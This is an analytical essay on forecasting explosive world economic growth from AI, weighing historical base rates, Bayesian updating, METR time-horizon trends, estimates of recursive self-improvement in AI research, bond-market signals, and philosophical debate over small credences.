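Davidson asks how likely it is that world output will grow by more than 30% in a single year by 2100. He finds two trends that suggest different answers. Output per head in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, while growth in total world output has accelerated over 10,000 years. He would trust the recent trend more for the near future because the data are better, and give the long trend increasing weight for later dates.

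He argues that some credence in explosive growth is justified even for someone who trusts no theory of growth. The growth rate has risen greatly several times, and such a person doesn't know why, so about 120 years of steady growth would be too little evidence to rule out another rise.

This argument supports a credence above zero but doesn't determine how far above. Someone who doesn't know why growth rose also cannot rule out that it will fall. Davidson accepts this and considers stagnation highly plausible too. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years just to keep growth in output per head constant, and slower population growth could mean fewer new researchers.

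Few economists would accept the premise of complete ignorance. In Kremer's explanation, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, so growth accelerated until families began to have fewer children around 1880. If this explanation is right, past accelerations do not by themselves make another one likely, because their cause is gone. Davidson suggests that AI systems that can do human work could take the place of population growth, since higher output could then pay for more of them.

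### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu work through this argument in several growth models in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. One model has output Y = A × K^β, where A is productivity and K is all capital, including the machines that do people's work. Research raises A, although ideas get harder to find. They use an estimate from American data that a 1% increase in research input eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. Growth is then hyperbolic if β is above 0.68 (1 − 0.32), so it would accelerate even if doubling the capital raised output by only about 60%.

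A second model leaves out technological progress altogether. Output is divided between ordinary capital and AI workers, and both stocks grow through investment. With a labour share of 70% and other figures for the US economy, output grows by more than 30% a year if one AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people invest. From estimates of the price of computing and of how much computation a human brain does, Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at a cost of about $15,000. An investment share of 20% is then enough. Many economies invest that much already, so the result depends mainly on whether software can match the brain's efficiency and do most human jobs.

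They go through nine objections and find none decisive. Regulation could prevent explosive growth, for example, but countries would probably have to keep coordinating despite strong incentives not to. Scarce land or energy could also hold growth back, though they think few critics have worked out the growth rate at which this would happen.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against high confidence in that estimate. Some objections remain credible, and the prediction extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. By their account, Davidson tentatively puts the probability at 30%, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. His overall probability must therefore be lower, so the two reviews differ considerably even though they rely on similar theory.

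The definition of explosive growth requires output to exceed its highest previous level by 30%, so that rapid recovery after a war or disaster doesn't inflate the count of past episodes.

### Forecasts based on the modern record

Long-range forecasts based on the past century look very different. In the survey by Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, discussed earlier, the central forecast is that world output per head will grow 2.1% a year. If the distribution is normal, there is an 80% chance that growth will be between 0.7% and 3.5% a year. At those rates, output per head in 2100 would be between 1.9 and 22 times its 2010 level, so even these forecasts leave the size of the future economy very uncertain.

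Davidson discusses what appears to be the same survey. Every expert gave at least a 90% chance that average growth would stay below 5%, and the fitted normal distributions imply a far less than 1% chance of explosive growth.

He doubts that the survey settles the matter. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, and the organisers showed them growth data only for 1900 to 2000. The organisers did not ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance, so the figure of far less than 1% for explosive growth comes largely from the shape of the normal curve. An average over 90 years can also hide a late change. If output per head grew by 2% a year until 2090 and by 30% a year for the last decade, the average would be only 5.1%. An expert could think this had a 5% chance and still answer as the experts did.

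Published projections have a related weakness. According to Davidson, most of the models economists use to project output to 2100 assume that technology improves at a constant rate, so steady growth is built into them. The projections would be stronger evidence against acceleration if they explained why that rate should stay constant. Davidson thinks some newer growth models do explain this, at least for an economy where people still do the research.

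### How the choice of record changes the base rate

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. One way to calculate it is to count the times world growth first passed 0.03%, 0.3% and 3%, using Davidson's dates, and assume that such events arrive at a constant average rate. The last column of the table gives the resulting chance of another such event in the 74 years from 2026 to 2100.

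| Record | Thresholds passed | Average rate | Chance of another by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10,000 years | 3 | one per 3,300 years | 2% |
| Last 200 years | 1 | one per 200 years | 31% |
| Last 70 years | 0 | none | 0% |

The estimates range from zero to almost a third, and they don't consistently rise or fall as the record gets shorter. The middle estimate depends on a single event just after 1900, so it would drop to zero if the record started in 1910.

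The zero in the last row is much weaker evidence than it looks. If growth passed a new threshold once a century on average, there would be a 50% chance of it passing none in 70 years, and a 52% chance of it passing another by 2100.

The long record contains more events, but its average is misleading because the events came closer together over time. The gap between the second and third events was about a thirteenth of the gap between the first and second. Averaging over calendar time gives a century of Bronze Age farming the same weight as a century of industrial research.

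Hanson's approach in effect counts doublings of output instead of years, which corrects for this. If output grows by 3% a year, it will double 3.2 more times by 2100. If a new mode begins about once every eight doublings, the chance of one beginning in that time is about 33%. The 2% in the table comes from the same long history, so counting doublings instead of years matters as much as the choice of record.

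AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says it is unclear whether forecasters should rely on the long record of acceleration or the short one of stagnant growth. The calendar average over 10,000 years seems the hardest to defend, because it ignores the strongest pattern in the data. Otherwise, the choice depends on beliefs about causes. If ideas and output drive change, doublings are the natural unit. If the acceleration depended on population growth that has since slowed, both long-run figures are too high unless something else replaces population growth as a driver.

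World output has not grown by 30% in any year on record. The base rates above are for a tenfold rise in the growth rate from any starting level, so applying them to the next rise assumes that going from 3% to 30% is no harder than going from 0.3% to 3%.

Credences of 2% and 31% lead to quite different near-term forecasts. Suppose the forecaster in the running example gives one of these credences to 30% growth starting immediately and keeps the other two hypotheses in their old proportion. The fast hypothesis starts to contribute more to the mean than the 3% hypothesis after about 14 years if its credence is 2%, and after about two years if it is 31%.

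### Firms and the persistence of extreme growth

World history contains too few accelerations to show how long an extreme growth rate usually lasts, but companies provide far more cases. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar, 2022) uses 63,601 analysts' forecasts of company sales, together with the sales that followed.

Sales growth has fat tails, even after Larsen-Hallock and colleagues divide each firm's growth by its own typical deviation from its average. This suggests that ordinary firms also have extreme years, and that the fat tails aren't only due to some firms always being more volatile than others.

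In the study, when a firm's growth is moderately above its average, about 30% of the difference carries over to the next year. For very high growth, the relationship between one year's growth and the next flattens and even turns slightly negative. Very bad years tend to be followed by strong growth, at least among firms that survive.

Their explanation divides growth into a persistent part, which follows a normal distribution, and a temporary part with fat tails, so an extreme year is much more likely to come from the temporary part. In a simplified version, suppose the persistent part has a standard deviation of 1 and the temporary part follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. If growth is 10 units above average, the best estimate of the persistent part is only about 0.4. If growth is 20 units above average, the estimate falls to 0.2, because persistent growth is even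 less likely to explain such a large value. If the temporary part had the same variance but followed a normal distribution, the estimates would be 2.5 and 5.

The analysts seem to miss this. They react too little to moderate sales news and too much to extreme sales news, as they would if they expected the same percentage of every surprise to carry over. Similarly, moderate stock gains tend to continue and extreme ones tend to reverse.

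Firms are an imperfect guide to the world economy. A company can double its sales by buying a competitor or winning one large contract, and neither would double world output. The study also covers single years, while the accelerations in the historical record lasted for centuries, long enough for historians to detect them. The firm data are still relevant because a fast-growth hypothesis dominates the mean only if its growth rate persists, and the most extreme growth rates among firms persist least. If world output behaves similarly, several years of growth at 6% would be better evidence of a lasting acceleration than one year at 30%.

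## What recent growth data can and cannot rule out

World output growth of about 3% a year is overwhelming evidence that the economy is not already growing at 30% a year, because a single year's figures would show growth that fast. But it is almost no evidence against a switch to 30% at some unknown later date, since this year's figures should look ordinary whether or not the switch is coming.

### One year of ordinary growth

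Bayes' rule determines how far an observation should move a person's credences. The odds between two hypotheses after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose that yearly growth varies around its underlying rate with a standard deviation σ of 2 percentage points, independently each year and with a normal distribution. The forecaster with credences of 20%, 79% and 1% in growth of 1%, 3% and 30% then observes a year of exactly 3%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the 3% hypothesis over a rival whose rate differs by d is

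exp(d²/(2σ²))

The 30% hypothesis misses by 27 points, or 13.5 standard deviations, so the ratio is about 4 × 10³⁹. Her credence in it falls from 1% to about 3 × 10⁻⁴². Her credence in 1% growth, which misses by only one standard deviation, falls from 20% to 13%.

This cut is large enough to matter even to someone who maximises expected value. A tenfold cut in credence would delay the crossover with the 3% hypothesis by 8.5 years, but this cut moves it from year 16 to year 354. A second year of 3% growth would delay it by another 337 years.

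Those figures depend heavily on the thin tail of the normal distribution. If yearly shocks follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, a miss of 27 points is much less surprising. The likelihood ratio drops to about 34,000, the credence in 30% growth falls to one in 2.8 million, and the crossover comes in year 55. Even so, a few ordinary years in a row would move the crossover centuries into the future.

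### Small differences take decades

It is much harder to tell 2% growth from 3%. The natural test is to average growth over n years and see whether the result is above or below 2.5%. The average has a standard deviation of 2/√n points, and the midpoint is half a point from either rate. To be wrong only 5% of the time, whichever rate is true, the half point has to equal 1.645 standard deviations. Therefore

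n = (2 × 1.645 × σ/d)² = (2 × 1.645 × 2/1)² ≈ 43 years

The required time falls with the square of the gap. Telling 3% from 5% takes 11 years, and telling 3% from 10% takes one.

The estimate of 43 years is optimistic, because good and bad years tend to cluster. If 30% of each year's deviation from average growth carries over to the next year, the test needs about 80 years. By then, an economy growing at 3% would be more than twice as large as one that started at the same size and grew at 2%.

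### A switch that has not happened yet

Suppose that the economy grows at 3% but has a one in a thousand chance each year of switching permanently to 30%. Under this hypothesis, a year without a switch has a probability of 99.9%, so each such year multiplies the hypothesis's odds relative to steady 3% growth by 0.999. After 43 years without a switch, long enough to tell 2% growth from 3%, those odds have fallen by about 4%.

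To find the mean, let h be the yearly chance of a switch, treated as continuous, and s the date when it happens. The index in year T is e^(0.03T) if no switch has occurred, and e^(0.03s) × e^(0.3(T − s)) if it occurred in year s. Weighting each possibility by its probability gives

mean = e^(−hT) × e^(0.03T) + ∫₀ᵀ h e^(−hs) × e^(0.03s + 0.3(T − s)) ds

With h = 0.001, this works out as

mean = e^(0.029T) + (0.001/0.271) × (e^(0.3T) − e^(0.029T))

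| Year | Chance that a switch has happened | Index with steady 3% growth | Mean with a possible switch | Share of the mean from switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.35 | 1.41 | 5% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.82 | 3.27 | 45% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 2.46 | 32.3 | 93% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 4.48 | 12,067 | 99.96% |

In the long run, the possible switch adds as much to the mean as a 0.37% credence (0.001/0.271) in 30% growth starting today. Nearly all of that comes from early switches, because they leave the most time for fast growth. Switches in the first five years have a total probability of 0.5% but account for 74% of the contribution from all switches to the year-30 mean. The median stays on the 3% path for almost 700 years.

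How long the fast growth lasts matters even more than how likely it is to start. If it always ended after ten years and growth then returned to 3%, the year-30 mean would be 3.2 instead of 32.

Some economic theories also predict a switch of this kind. *Explosive growth from AI automation* recounts a model by Robin Hanson in which output grows by 4.3% a year until machines can do most jobs cheaply, and then at roughly the pace of computing, about 40% a year. The paper also credits the standard theory of research-driven growth with explaining why growth has been steady in recent decades, and the same theory predicts explosive growth once AI can replace workers. Another year of 3% growth cannot count against a theory that predicts 3% growth until then, so the evidence has to come from signs that AI is close to being able to replace workers.

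### How slowly quiet years lower the estimate

So far the yearly chance of a switch has been known. If it is unknown, quiet years do provide some evidence that it is low. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is the classic estimate. It starts by treating every yearly chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n years without a switch, the chance of one next year is

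1/(n + 2)

and the chance of at least one in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1).

After 70 quiet years, the rule gives a 1.4% chance of a switch next year and a 30% chance within 30 years. After another 30 quiet years, those figures are still 1.0% and 23%. The yearly chance falls to 0.1% only after 998 quiet years in total.

The estimate also depends heavily on its starting point. Before any data, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of a switch in the first year, which is far too high for the world economy. A more sceptical forecaster might start with a yearly chance of one in a thousand, held as firmly as if she had already seen 998 years without a switch. Another 70 such years would lower her estimate only to one in 1,070. Someone who started with Laplace's rule would have an estimate about 15 times as high after the same 70 years, even though both had updated correctly.

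Averages respond just as slowly to quiet years. With Laplace's estimate after 70 quiet years, the mean index 30 years ahead is roughly 390. If the index is reset to 1 after 100 quiet years, the mean 30 years ahead is still about 280. The additional 30 quiet years reduce the mean by less than a third, even though each of those decades seemed to count against the fast forecast.

### How many observations it takes to detect acceleration

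A forecaster who cannot rule out a later acceleration might still be able to notice it early. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates how early this is possible in its model of AI research.

The observer has to choose between two hypotheses. Under steady growth, improvements arrive at a constant average rate. Under acceleration, each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, so by the kth improvement the two hypotheses differ by kℓ. The evidence from each wait grows with the square of this difference. Adding up the squares over n waits gives a total proportional to ℓ²n³, and the test becomes reliable once this total passes a fixed threshold. The required number of observations is therefore proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). For a 5% chance of error either way and small ℓ, it is

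n ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

If each improvement speeds up research by an eighth as much, the observer needs four times as many observations.

The table gives Li and his co-authors' exact thresholds and the capability reached by the time of the decision. The starting pace is the same as before, a doubling every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Observations needed | Capability at the decision, as a multiple of the start | Average time to the decision, months | Time left before the singularity, months (5% to 95% range) |
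|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 17 | 11.4 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Doubling | 9 | 512 | 17.3 | 0.85 to 2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000 | 24.9 | 0.08 to 0.64 |

Acceleration made of many small steps takes the most observations to detect, but it gives the most warning because the observations come quickly. When progress comes in a few large jumps, five observations are enough, but by then the singularity is usually less than three weeks away.

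The test assumes ideal conditions for the observer. She knows the starting rate and exactly how much each improvement would speed up research. Any acceleration begins with the first improvement in her record. She sees every improvement as it arrives and decides only once, after a number of observations fixed in advance. Checking after each improvement would cause more false alarms. If she does not know the starting rate, an unproven calculation suggests she needs about 1.6 times as many observations. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations is enough.

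Real observers also have to decide what counts as an improvement. The paper's example is a set of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. Counting manuscripts doesn't measure how many useful ideas they contain, and counting model releases or experiments has the same problem.

Knowing that growth is accelerating doesn't tell us exactly when the singularity will come either. When each improvement is a doubling, the time left is uncertain by about 37% of its average, however close the singularity is. Someone who needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready has to start while the expected wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. In this calibration the wait is 4.5 months at the outset, so even starting then would give her less than a 95% chance.

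### Three doubling times from one series

One of the best-known recent series on AI capability comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives doubling times of 196.5 days for the period since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024.

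| Start of the series | Doubling time, days | Growth over two years | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 13-fold | 172-fold |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 48-fold | 2,300-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 302-fold | 91,000-fold |

If a forecaster gives the three trends equal credence, her mean forecast is a 121-fold rise over two years and her median is 48-fold. The fastest trend accounts for 83% of the mean. Averaging the number of doublings instead of the fold increases gives a 57-fold rise. Over four years, her mean is about 31,000-fold, her median is 2,300-fold, and the fastest trend accounts for 97% of the mean. A reasonable person could consider this trend quite likely, unlike the fastest hypothesis in the running example, so its dominance can't be dismissed as the effect of a far-fetched possibility.

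The three figures are not independent, because all three series include the data since 2024. Their order suggests that progress sped up, but it doesn't show whether the doubling time fell once and then stayed constant or is still falling. A single fall suggests a regime switch, while a continuing fall suggests growth faster than any exponential, and the two forecasts soon diverge.

In March 2026, METR reported a correction that lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). If the full 20% applied at the end of a two-year rise but not at its start, a 302-fold increase would become 242-fold. The choice of starting date affects the increase much more.

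The limited length of METR's tasks is a more serious problem. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In the January series, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 320 minutes. From there, the time horizon would reach 16 hours in 140 days on the fastest trend and 311 days on the slowest. The measurements would therefore become unreliable within a year, just as they would be most useful for telling the trends apart.

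### Whether AI research feeds on itself

AI capability can improve quickly for reasons other than AI itself, such as more chips and more researchers. Knowing how much of the progress AI is causing helps forecast whether that progress will accelerate.

In September 2026, Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, argued that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months. Their main argument, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, is that AI systems can be copied, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands of people who now do frontier AI research. These AI systems would then help build better successors.

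The outcome depends on the returns to research, r, which measures whether better software speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. If r is above 1 and research is fully automated, progress accelerates. In *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on a Chinese news site, 董 reports central estimates of r from about 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* gives 1.39 as the central value in Chan and colleagues' own calculation. It also gives a 90% credible interval of 0.73 to 2.09 for one estimate, which includes values at which progress would slow down even with full automation.

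In the calculation, each doubling of software quality takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is roughly ten times as fast as at the start. Chan and his co-authors also discuss limits on computing power and data, and research steps that have to happen one after another.

GovAI cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic was measuring its own work, and the share cannot keep growing exponentially, because an exponential curve through the two figures would pass 100% about two months later.

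### Measuring the strength of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to accelerate progress by itself, without growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. They express its strength as a product of three numbers:

- the returns to research
- how much research effort rises when AI capability rises
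- how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient, meaning that they need less computing power for the same result

If the product is above 1, each round of progress produces proportionally more progress than the last. If it is below 1, progress slows once the outside inputs stop growing.

They estimate the returns to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each 2.7-fold increase in training compute (one natural-log unit) has raised the index by about 6.5 points, and they assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The product is then above 1 only if one index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

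The estimate of the actual figure is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.56.

That is below the threshold, but the margin depends on the inputs. The table repeats the calculation with other values. Its last two columns use the central and highest estimates of r given above.

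| Productivity gain over 16 index points | Loop strength, r = 1 | Loop strength, r = 1.39 | Loop strength, r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.07 |
| 8-fold | 0.84 | 1.17 | 1.61 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Research also needs computing power, so faster engineers don't raise research effort in proportion. If labour makes up a third of research effort, a fourfold gain for workers raises the total only about 1.6-fold, and the strength of the loop falls to 0.19 with r = 1. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which, with the fourfold gain, would put the strength of the loop at 1.18.

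The current data therefore favour a loop that is not yet self-sustaining but don't rule out one that is. Cunningham and colleagues also believe that the effect of capability on research is increasing, so an average over the past 16 points may understate the effect of the next point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

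This result is consistent with Chan's argument. In Chan's calculation, full automation makes the research workforce grow in proportion to software quality, so the loop's strength equals r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength while people still do much of the work. That strength can be 0.56 today and above 1 after automation, as in a regime switch.

The speed of progress is a poor guide to whether the loop is above or below the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. For example, at a feedback strength of 0.56, feedback eventually multiplies the growth due to outside inputs by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. Progress would be very fast while chips and staff kept increasing, but it would fade if they stopped increasing.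 According to the paper, organisations that share improvements can together be above the threshold even when each one alone is below it, so measurements from a single company could miss that the group has crossed it.

An acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe two processes that both use computing power, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half, cutting the improvable one's use to zero doubles overall efficiency, and then that source of growth is exhausted. They call such episodes growth spurts. A spurt, like the ten-year burst of output growth, adds much less to a long-run mean than a permanent change would.

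### Signs of acceleration in output

Progress in algorithms can speed up without economic growth speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise output. Narrow abilities could accelerate first because programs can check a faster algorithm automatically, while much other useful work is harder to verify.

So far, AI's measured contribution to GDP is small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years.

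GDP figures alone could neither confirm nor refute that expectation. An extra 0.8% over three years is about 0.27 percentage points a year. With yearly noise of 2 points, the test that needs 43 years to distinguish 2% growth from 3% would need about 600 years to detect a difference this small. Asking firms directly is more informative, though executives may misjudge the effect.

Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, the outcome depends on whether information technology can easily replace other inputs. If it can, the fast-growing part of the economy takes up an ever larger share, and overall growth rises towards that part's rate. If it can't, information technology's products become cheap and the slow sectors continue to hold growth back, which economists call a Baumol effect. *Explosive growth from AI automation* describes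 a model in which this effect limits growth even when almost everything is automated.

Nordhaus tested for signs of an approaching singularity, such as whether productivity growth was speeding up and whether capital was taking a larger share of income. He concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the current generation of AI, but the newer survey evidence gives no reason yet to reverse his conclusion.

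A sector's share of the economy can reveal a change before total growth does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If a sector starts at 0.1% of the economy and triples every year at constant prices, while everything else grows at 3%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to total growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.7 in the third and 4.8 in the fourth. With 2 points of yearly noise, total growth would look normal for about three years, but by then the sector's share would have risen to 2.4%.

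Such a sector may not keep growing, because its prices may fall or it may run short of chips, electricity or money. Political opposition can also slow it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local resistance stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What interest rates reveal

Bond prices depend on what investors expect, so they might contain information about growth that has not started yet. *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, argued that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or expect AI to kill everyone. Since long-term real rates were low, the paper concluded that investors expected neither outcome in the next few decades.

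Under the Ramsey rule introduced earlier, r = ρ + ηg, the interest rate equals the growth rate if utility is logarithmic and there is no pure time preference. Investors certain of 30% growth would then demand 30% interest, but safe long-term bonds do not pay that much.

A small credence in fast growth is much harder to detect in bond prices. Suppose investors have the running example's credences and value a bond that pays one unit of consumption in 30 years. The payment is worth e^(−0.3), e^(−0.9) or e^(−9) today under the three hypotheses. Its expected value is 0.469, which corresponds to an interest rate of 2.52%. If investors dropped the 30% hypothesis and scaled up the other two credences, the rate would be 2.49%.

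The 1% credence therefore changes the rate by about 0.03 percentage points, less than many routine movements in bond markets. The fast hypothesis makes the bond almost worthless, so all it can do is remove its own 1% of probability from the price. More generally, a credence p in growth that fast raises the 30-year rate by about −ln(1 − p)/30:

| Investors' credence in 30% growth | Rise in the 30-year real rate, percentage points |
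|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 26% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely, but investors could still give it a 1% chance. At that probability, the fast hypothesis accounts for 97% of the mean index in year 30. A rise of one percentage point in interest rates could reflect investors giving explosive growth a 26% chance, but it could also come from government borrowing, tighter monetary policy or a change in how much people want to save.

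Investors may also be wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that anyone confident of fast growth could profit by betting on higher interest rates. But such a bet can lose money for years before the forecast comes true, and few traders can wait that long. Investors may also have thought little about a change that has never happened. In that case, bond prices mostly reflect the same decades of 3% growth everyone else has seen, and treating bond prices as separate evidence would count those decades twice.

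## How much credence an untested fast-growth model deserves

Neither growth data nor bond prices can rule out a later switch to very fast growth. Some philosophers think a modest credence in possibilities of this kind is enough to make the expected future enormous. Applied to growth, their argument has three steps:

- Nobody can exclude the fast-growth model.
- A model that nobody can exclude deserves some credence, say 1%.
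- One per cent of an enormous quantity is still enormous.

In the running example, giving 1% credence to 30% growth raises the mean index in year 50 from 3.9 to about 32,700.

### Testing the three steps

The first step holds only for fast growth that has not started yet, and a defender can keep it true by postponing the starting date whenever new data arrive.

The 1% is harder to defend. Nobody can exclude the hypothesis that 30% growth begins in 2027, or in 2028, or in any other year up to 2226. These 200 hypotheses are incompatible, so credences in them can't add up to more than 100%, but giving each one 1% would make a total of 200%. A forecaster could give 1% to the whole group instead, but she would need a reason to divide up the possibilities that way. Being unable to exclude a model supports giving it some credence above zero, but doesn't support any particular number.

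The final step is correct arithmetic if the payoff is proportional to size, but it assumes that credence doesn't fall as the predicted size increases. Growth of 60% a year for 50 years would multiply the index by 10 trillion, and nobody can strictly rule that out either. If this model also gets 1% credence, the mean rises to about 100 billion, and a faster-growth model given the same credence would raise it further.

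### Chappell's rule

Chappell defends a more careful version. He borrows the phrase "rule in, not out" from the blogger Scott Alexander, who used it about thinkers, and applies it to models of the future. He argues that one credible model with extremely high stakes is enough to rule those stakes in.

One of Chappell's examples is economic growth. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney are unconvinced by the economist Tyler Cowen's case for compounding growth as a way to improve the far future. Chappell accepts that doubts about whether growth could continue for so long and keep making lives better are reasonable. But he thinks the important question is whether Cowen's model deserves some credence, and he suspects it does.

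He makes an exception when an equally extreme possibility offsets the high stakes. He also lets people give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think it deserves one. He gives such a credence to the claim of "Pascal's mugger", a stranger who demands money and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic.

With these exceptions, the rule doesn't mean that every model should get 1% credence. It corrects the mistake of treating the most likely model's prediction as the expected value. In the running example, showing that the fast model is probably false doesn't bring the year-30 mean down from 83 to the 2.5 that the most likely model predicts.

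### The chance that an argument is flawed

Chappell's rule draws on work about very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is a catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand, the total chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

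A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk from an accelerator in New York was below two in a billion a year. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The accelerator had run for five years before two researchers found and repaired a gap in the safety argument.

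The formula also applies to the forecaster's credence of about 3 × 10⁻⁴² in 30% growth after one ordinary year. That figure assumes that shocks are normally distributed, and she should not be so sure that they are. If she applies the same two chances of one in a thousand, her credence becomes about one in a million, and the fast hypothesis overtakes the 3% hypothesis after about 50 years instead of 354.

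Over long horizons, we therefore need more confidence that the 30% hypothesis is false than any economic argument can supply if we want to keep it from dominating the expected value. In year 20, it contributes less than the 3% hypothesis if we give it a credence below 0.36%. That credence has to be below one in 920,000 in year 50 and below one in 670 billion in year 100.

None of this shows that the credence should be 1%. The formula needs a value for P(X | not A), the chance of the event if the argument against it fails, and Ord and colleagues say this term is generally the hardest to evaluate. If an argument against fast growth is flawed, a forecaster goes back to whatever she believed before she heard it.

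Ord and colleagues consider the objection that the principle would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous and the expected losses balance. This reply also limits the principle, because it means a possibility needs a mechanism before it can change a decision. Feedback between output and the number of AI workers provides a mechanism for fast growth from AI, but there is none for growth at 30% for a thousand years.

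### Thorstad's reply

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism, objected to Chappell's reasoning in December 2025, calling it the "nontrivial probability gambit." By his account, someone defending a claim that critics call implausible and poorly supported assigns it a 1% probability anyway, without offering new evidence.

Thorstad criticises the "time of perils" hypothesis, which longtermists use to argue that preventing extinction now would secure a vast future. In the version he considers, the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe is perhaps 10–20% this century, but within a few centuries it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low for a million years or more. He sees no reason to give this combination of claims a prior probability anywhere near 1%. Strong claims about the far future are easy to invent, and most must have tiny probabilities because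 they contradict one another. As an example, he imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and says he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

He adds that each use of the gambit lowers the conclusion's credence. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims and each gets 1%, the conclusion gets one in ten billion. That greatly reduces the expected value when the amount of value at stake is fixed. With exponential growth, giving the 30% hypothesis such a low credence only delays its crossover with the 3% hypothesis from year 16 to year 84. But the 30% hypothesis then has to include 84 years of uninterrupted growth, and that claim needs its own support.

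Chappell replied in the discussion that followed that Thorstad had misread him, because he had used the 1% as an illustration while explaining how expected value works. He had been responding to an earlier paper in which Thorstad doubted the importance of reducing extinction risk because the time of perils hypothesis was "probably false". That conclusion would follow only if the hypothesis had a negligible probability of being true.

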